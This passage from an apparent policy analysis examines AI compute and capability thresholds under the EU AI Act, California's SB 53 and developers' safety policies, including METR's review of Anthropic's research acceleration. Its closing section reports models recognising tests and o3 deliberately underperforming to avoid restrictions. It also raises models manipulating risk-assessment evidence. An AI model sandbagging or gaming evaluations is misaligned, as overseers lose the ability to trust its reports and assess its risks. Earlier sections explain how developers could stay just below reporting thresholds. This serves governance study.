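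The lawyers' reading of the exemption is plainer, but other parts of the Act support the Commission. In July the European Commission stated that providers must evaluate advanced models and assess their risks before placing them on the EU market. That duty would mean little if providers could not breach it before release. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle also begins with its main training run, and the recitals call for continuous risk assessment and, where appropriate, cybersecurity throughout that lifecycle.

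The outcome may therefore depend largely on which models escaped. If one was a version of a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission can argue that the test was part of a covered model's life, so the exemption for research before release would not apply. If the company released the model later, the Commission can argue that its pre-release assessment was inadequate. The Commission's position is weakest for a model that never reached the market, however much damage the model did. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point, as with the high-risk rules.

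The Commission also depends on the companies for most of its evidence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders, which pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to check declared compute and evaluation results. The Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, under an implementing regulation it adopted in 2026.

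Stanciuc reported on December 6 that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

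## How well training compute tracks capability

The American and EU thresholds are both based on the assumption that training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. That assumption has become less reliable since officials chose the numbers in 2023, because developers now get much of a model's ability from methods that a training total measures badly or leaves out.

### Estimating the operations in a training run

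As a rule of thumb, the compute used to train a language model, measured in operations, is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. A "mixture of experts" model sends each token to a few specialised parts, and the formula counts only the parameters in use, known as active parameters. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13) operations, or 9.6×10^25, which is 4 percent below the American threshold of 10^26. With 42 trillion tokens the total would be about 1.01×10^26, so a developer could stay below the threshold by stopping training slightly early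 and still have almost as good a model.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed the chips achieve. That share is uncertain, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training. A developer that assumed 30 percent when its chips had achieved 35 percent would report 9.4×10^25 operations for a run that took 1.1×10^26.

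### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argued that compute was the best available measure for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention. Their main reason was scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall at a predictable rate as training compute grows. Models that predict text better also tend to do better at other tasks.

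Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training, and a cloud company could confirm the figure without seeing the developer's data or designs. Training cost rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts small laboratories. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 rental prices, the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. They also thought compute was hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a worse model, whereas it might be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark without weakening the model much.

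They called compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" because every link between the two is loose. They therefore wanted compute thresholds to be an initial filter. Developers of models above the threshold would notify the government and test their models, and the test results would determine most of the safeguards. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a number in this way, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create.

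### Hooker's case against it

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", pointing to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

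These comparisons use model size, which is only one of the two quantities in the formula. BLOOM trained on about 366 billion tokens, using 3.9×10^23 operations. Llama-3 8B has less than a twentieth of BLOOM's parameters but trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it used 7.2×10^23 operations, nearly twice as many. A small model that beats BLOOM may therefore have used more compute. The Falcon example is better evidence for Hooker, because Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and used about 3.8×10^24 operations, five times as many as the model that beat it.

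Hooker attributed such results to cleaner data, better training methods and better designs, and warned that a new kind of design could make any fixed threshold irrelevant. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, she found no justification for the chosen thresholds, and she said researchers were poor at predicting the scale at which a specific ability would appear. President Biden's order had a separate threshold for biological models, which already covered xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that exceeded it sixfold but did not clearly pose more danger than earlier models.

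Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's critique lacked nuance about what thresholds were for. A filter only has to separate models worth examining from the rest, so it can tolerate a few large models that perform badly. Both sides agreed that compute was a crude proxy for capability, but Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the relationship to be gradual, while Hooker thought it was already changing rapidly.

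### Reasoning models

Hooker was right about the speed. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to a joint article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Within about a year of Hooker's essay, developers were getting large gains from a later stage that used a form of reinforcement learning, in which they gave models problems, let them reason at length, and adjusted them to favour the attempts that worked.

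The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on difficult mathematics problems. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer on each question. In the article's judgment, the same amount of additional pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

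These results undercut Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training compute. They had argued that later stages usually added about 1 percent to the total (the most they had seen in a language model was 14 percent) and that no scaling law covered those stages. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent.

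The largest model is no longer reliably the best. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training. In its list of large models, Epoch estimates with low confidence that GPT-4.5 used about 6.4×10^25 operations. If that is roughly right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, was below the American threshold. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

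Compute still matters a great deal to the companies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, but its final training run accounted for a smaller share of the total.

### What California and the EU count

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model uses reinforcement learning in which the model generates 1.5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions. Generating them takes 1.2×10^24 operations (two per active parameter per token), and training on them takes another 3.6×10^24 (six per active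 parameter per token). This raises the total from 9.6×10^25 to 1.008×10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold.

If the developer left out the compute used to generate the attempts, its total would be 9.96×10^25, below the threshold. SB 53's wording probably does not allow that, since reinforcement learning requires the attempts. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, the total would have stayed at 9.6×10^25 however much reinforcement learning the developer added.

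A recital to the EU AI Act says that training compute includes compute used for all activities meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and "synthetic data generation", in which one model produces material for training another. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count compute the provider uses to improve the model after release.

The difference over synthetic data matters most for distillation. Training a small "student" model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6×10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's line and less than a twentieth of California's. If its "teacher" is the 400-billion-parameter model, generating each token takes another 8×10^11 operations. Having the teacher generate 8 trillion of the training tokens would therefore add 6.4×10^24 operations, bringing the student's total to exactly 10^25. A slightly larger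 share would make the student a presumed systemic-risk model in the EU. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so in California the student would probably still count as 3.6×10^24.

Neither text expressly counts the compute used to train the teacher model toward the student's total, although much of the student's ability comes from that training. The Commission's broad reading of "model" might include that compute when one company makes both models, but it would be much harder to apply to a rival that only bought the teacher's outputs.

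A different gap arises when another company modifies the model. Suppose the first developer publishes its model of 9.6×10^25 operations, and a second company uses 10^25 operations to improve it. The improved model has a total of 1.06×10^26, but SB 53 covers a developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount, and neither company used that much. Read literally, the law would treat the improved model as a frontier model but neither company as a frontier developer. In the EU, the first company would already be covered. The second normally would not be, because its modification used only about a tenth of the original compute and the guidelines' rule of thumb is a third.

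Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind list other work that the usual count of compute for pre-training and later training misses. Developers train separate "reward models" to judge a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. They also use models to filter training data and to build practice environments, including the tools and marking schemes. OpenAI researchers attributed part of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier".

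### Proposals for a fuller count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed a correction for each shortcut. A student model would be covered whenever its teacher was above the threshold, or regulators would allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an earlier model. That adjustment would count the 30-billion-parameter student as up to 3.6×10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold but below California's. The paper also proposed allowing for a saving of 20 to 76 percent when a developer enlarges an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

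Their rule for fine-tuning has held up less well. They suggested counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, because it takes roughly that much additional pre-training to measurably improve a model's text predictions. Routine fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent, so the rule would exempt thousands of small businesses. But text prediction was a poor guide to how much a model could gain from learning to reason. The extra training for o1 probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's training compute, so it would not have counted either.

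*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting everything a project uses, including teacher models, data preparation and discarded versions of the model. It cites DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported a direct cost of less than $6 million, which left out the cost of the more powerful model V3 had learned from. The paper also criticises the counting guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for excluding discarded work, since a developer could then label much of a project as discarded.

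They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that safety work never pushes a model over a threshold. They would also exempt models and data that anyone can download for free. A developer could exploit the second exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then downloading it, so they suggest counting anything the same developer released in, for example, the previous six months. Developers would have to justify each exemption and estimate in an itemised report that auditors could check.

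A full count is harder to game, but the broader it is, the more it resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, which reveals less about any one model. The total would also be harder for developers to forecast, because they don't know in advance how many experiments will fail, and this weakens the main practical advantage of compute as a test.

Outsiders have trouble checking even the narrow count. Epoch AI identified 33 published models at or above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and 22 more that it thought were below but could not rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch often inferred compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5×10^25, when the true figure was 7.9×10^24. An EU regulator relying on that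 estimate would have accused the developer of failing to report a model that was below the threshold.

### How many models will pass each line

Even if compute is counted perfectly, a fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306, and that 81 would exceed 10^26, with a range of 45 to 148. They also expected the number of newly covered models to rise each year.

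Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A steady growth rate between those figures would give a little over 100 at the end of 2028, somewhat more than Kumar and Manning expected. The projection for 2030 ranged from 61, if investment stalled and only a few companies kept building the biggest models, to 528 in a boom. It counts only notable models that involve a new training run, so a law that counted every fine-tuned version separately would cover more.

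Most of these models will be well behind the leaders. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continues, two years after the largest training run reached 10^26 operations, the leading model will have used 25 times as much. The developer of a new model at 10^26 will still have to publish a report on it under SB 53.

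### The same capability for less compute

Even as a fixed compute threshold covers more models, algorithmic progress makes it miss more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that progress at two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. At threefold, a developer needs a third of the previous year's compute to reach the same performance. The table applies several rates to a capability that first took 10^26 operations.

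| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 1.3×10^25 |
| 3× | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 3.7×10^24 |
| 6× | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 |
| 10× | 1×10^25 | 1×10^24 | 1×10^23 |

At every rate, the training compute needed for the capability falls below the American threshold within a year. It falls below the EU's threshold after about 16 months at a sixfold annual reduction and 40 months at a twofold one.

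The tenfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compared the training compute of pairs of models with matching ability. The yearly reductions in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and the paper describes the method as "quite unreliable". Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 suggests a lower rate. Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1×10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, beats it on most benchmarks and took about 3.3×10^24 operations, based on its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. That is at least a 6.4-fold reduction, or nearly threefold a year, but this leaves out the compute used for the model V3 learned from.

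A smooth yearly rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 compute levels) to one change, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the remainder came from a better balance between model size and training data. The gains were also much larger for models trained with more compute. At 10^16 operations, ten years of progress may have produced only about a twentyfold gain, while an earlier estimate put the overall gain at 22,000-fold. A regulator that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year could therefore be too strict for several years and then far too lax after one discovery.

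Cheaper chips let more people use these methods. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If algorithmic progress also cuts the compute needed threefold each year, a model that costs $70 million to train would cost about $4 million two years later.

### Compute spent on answers

A model also uses compute each time it answers, which is called inference. The model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8×10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 8×10^14 and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 8×10^16. Even the longer answer takes less than a billionth of the compute used in training, but it can be much better than the shorter one. A user can also have the model try a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt, or give it a search engine and tools for running code.

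Training compute totals don't capture these gains from inference compute, which come after training and depend on how much the user spends. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU's threshold, Biden's revoked order and the UK's developing rules, and found that none imposes duties based on inference compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute typically lets a developer reduce training compute about a hundredfold without losing performance. A model trained with 10^24 operations could therefore match one trained with 10^26 while remaining far below both the EU and American thresholds. For mathematics and coding, they estimated that using 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute could reduce training compute 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

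The substitution increases the compute needed for each answer. Suppose the smaller model has a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the training data, which together give the hundredfold saving in training compute. Each token takes a tenth as much compute to generate, but the user needs 100 to 1,000 times as many, so an answer takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as one from the larger model. A company serving millions of customers would not choose that, but a government looking for software vulnerabilities or a criminal with a few important questions might.

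In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used scores from OpenAI's reasoning models to argue that developers will depend increasingly on inference. He calculated that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Developers could manage such increases at first because they started from very little, but further increases will soon be impractical.

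A reply published by Epoch AI agreed that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for problems a model can already sometimes solve. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do things that no amount of inference would have made possible. The reply added that Ord's data were thin, that developers had probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since those models, and that the inference cost of any given ability falls quickly. On this view, training still limits what a model can do, and inference determines how much of that ability a particular user gets.

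Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that thresholds account for inference. A legislature could not just add inference compute to the training total, because nobody knows before release how much inference users will run. It could instead set a lower training threshold for models that can reason at length, or place duties on the companies that run the models. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and rules for cloud companies don't cover a model that someone runs on their own computer.

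### Filters, moving lines and relative lines

Most defenders of thresholds now argue that compute only has to identify which models to examine. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that new dangers would probably appear first in the models with the most training compute, because those had consistently been the leading language models. Writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind also expect frontier abilities to keep appearing in models near the top in training compute, even though they think compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability.

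Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, provided the duties are light. An unnecessary notification means some paperwork for a company, whereas an unnecessary independent audit is a much larger burden. The filter does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the more accurate test. Regulators therefore need another way to cover these models, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model whatever its compute. The filter also has to operate early. Erben and colleagues proposed that EU providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, according to the abstract in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

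Heim and Koessler accept that there are reasons both to raise and to lower a compute threshold. Raising it keeps the number of covered models manageable, while lowering it keeps up with algorithmic progress. The threshold should go up if regulators learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or if society develops better defences. It should come down if a dangerous ability takes less compute to reach.

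Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts itself to a percentile of the models released each year, using an index of several risk measures instead of compute alone. This would avoid slow amendments, but the cutoff would depend on which models are in the sample. If developers released 1,000 models in a year, the top 5 percent would be 50. If they also released 1,000 tiny ones, the top 5 percent would be 100, and 50 more models would be covered without any change in their abilities. Developers also could not know the cutoff until the year was over.

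A threshold relative to the largest training run avoids that problem. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They forecast that it would add only 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which a regulator could plan for. But when one company trains a large enough model, its competitors' models can drop out of coverage without having become any safer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6×10^26 operations to train, which would have raised the threshold to 4.6×10^25. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both at about 3.8×10^25, would then no longer have been covered.

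If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set relative to it also rises fivefold. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third. A model that can help someone build a weapon might be exactly at the threshold today, and a year later a developer could train an equally dangerous one with a fifteenth of the compute then needed for coverage. Relative thresholds suit duties to look for unknown dangers in new models. For a danger that regulators have already identified, the law needs a threshold that falls over time or a test of the capability itself.

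## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies

AI developers have tested their own models for dangerous abilities under written rules since 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. These rules were voluntary at first, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all built on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but lets those developers choose the capabilities at which stronger safeguards begin. Much of what the law requires of a company therefore depends on the capability thresholds the company sets for itself.

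### From a written threshold to a safeguard

These policies usually define a capability threshold in words rather than by a test score. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The other two thresholds concern models in a position to carry out catastrophic sabotage and models that automate research.

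Staff then gather evidence on whether the model meets the description by giving it exam questions or simulated projects, and sometimes by comparing people who have its help with people who don't. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is testers' effort to get the best performance they can from the model. A model may fail a task at first but succeed if testers let it reason at length, give it tools or allow many attempts. If it succeeds on 5 percent of attempts and can recognise a success, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, so a tester who allows only one will badly underestimate it.

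Anthropic's first policy relied on tests chosen in advance and required a safety margin between current models and the danger level. The company dropped both in October 2024, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand and the science could not support a precise margin. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues from whatever evidence it has. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, receive the report. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

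The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it was far enough below a threshold or had the required safeguards. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

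The safeguards for the lower weapons threshold include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), limits on who can bypass them, and protection against theft of the model. These safeguards can fail even when the threshold decision is right. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time.

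The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had these capabilities.

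### The threshold Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic meets its AI-research threshold if it has models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration". The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

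Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models from August to October 2026. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the evaluators. They guessed that AI accounted for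 perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace compared with its earlier rate | Figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Below 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| METR's estimate from Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same estimate under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
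| The same estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The threshold of 2 is inside METR's interval, so these figures could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already done so, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been reached in July. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from the public evidence in November that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material.

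Anthropic then settled the question with a forecast. On November 10, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in its published test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the second test concerns the company's rate of progress across many models.

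A law limited to demonstrated capability would not have applied on November 10. No test of Mythos 5.2 alone could show that Anthropic's research was speeding up, and a series of test scores shows an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier amendment that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards.

OpenAI's 2025 framework shows how much the wording of a threshold matters. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024 and sustains this for several months. Anthropic working at twice its old pace would be well short of that fivefold speedup. OpenAI's second test also depends on demonstrated performance, because the speedup must last for months.

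Even "doubling" is ambiguous, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Cotra estimated that researchers would need to work roughly ten times as fast to double the rate of progress, because growth in computing power also contributes and new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. If the threshold had meant doubling productivity, the company would have passed it long before November.

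### Who held the evidence

A threshold based on expectation gives earlier warning, but only the developer can see most of what the expectation is based on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Zinner notes that the redactions included forecasts for future models, and that the filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

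Someone who tested only released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as one jump on an otherwise steady trend. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Access to internal documents also mattered. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, but the private report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor".

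It is unclear whether the November declaration hurt Anthropic. It invites closer regulation, but it is also evidence to prospective shareholders that the company's research is speeding up. A developer with more to lose could have declared nothing based on the same figures. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a regulator required to prove a doubling would probably fail, as would a company required to disprove one.

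The declaration also left unclear when some duties begin. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. The reviewers must see the full report, except for anything Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. But the company declared the threshold met without designating a model, so it could argue that the review duty has not started. A statute that combined a company-wide test with model-by-model duties would have the same problem.

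Other safeguards at this threshold include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats, including misconduct by the AI systems themselves. Anthropic also plans to become better than outside bug hunters at finding ways around its own safeguards. It met a version of that goal for its biological weapons classifiers in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

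Anthropic's policy commits it to delay in certain cases, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, but does not make a pause automatic. On November 30 the company nevertheless announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

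### How long a biology trial takes

A developer can at least consult its own records when assessing a model's capability in AI research, but testing whether a model helps people do dangerous biology requires recruiting people and observing them in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran such a study with 153 novices between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned each person either to use AI models or to rely on the internet without them, and compared how many in each group completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

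About 5 percent of the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the other group, a difference of one person. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further before they failed. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore found no significant effect, but it could not exclude a large one. Because so few people finished, a trial would need about 630 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

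The trial's results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended, and developers had released stronger models by then. A regulator that waited for such a trial before covering a model would always be judging an earlier generation.

In May 2025, before the trial began, Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold then in force. The trial suggests that this was cautious for mid-2025 models, but doesn't show that the caution was misplaced. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower weapons threshold (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*). In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

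These judgments are consistent with the results of Hong and colleagues, who tested older models. Their study of novices also provides little evidence about the higher threshold, which concerns well-resourced teams that include people with recent doctorates. Evidence about that threshold will always be indirect, because nobody could safely run the decisive experiment, which would let such a team try to develop a new weapon.

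### Weak elicitation and the choice of tests

A developer that wants to stay below its threshold can test less thoroughly. A model may score poorly because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which. In a 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

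Anthropic's first policy set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation. Anthropic later replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort a real adversary would make. The new requirement is closer to what matters but harder to audit, because an inspector has to judge how hard a criminal group would try instead of counting compute.

The developer also chooses which evidence to count. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The report drew on a survey of the company's own staff, and METR criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. Earlier METR research had found that people answering such surveys are poorly calibrated. According to METR, the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites. If a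 policy leaves the choice of evidence open, a developer could deliberately pick weak evidence without breaking it, though none of these findings shows that Anthropic did so.

### Models that recognise tests

Models can make capability tests unreliable by recognising them or deliberately underperforming. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes underperformed deliberately when a high score appeared to threaten its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could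 go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent for products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the discrepancy by measuring emissions from cars as they were driven.

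Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat on emissions tests, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Checking behaviour in ordinary use is also less effective for AI, because a car pollutes every time someone drives it, but a model may never receive a request that reveals its most dangerous ability. The developer also holds most of the records of the model's use.

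The problem is worst at the research threshold. Anthropic notes that by the time models reach that threshold, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and it recommends that developers consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. An outside tester would need to know how much of the assessment the model under test helped write.

### Saturated tests and a fixed score

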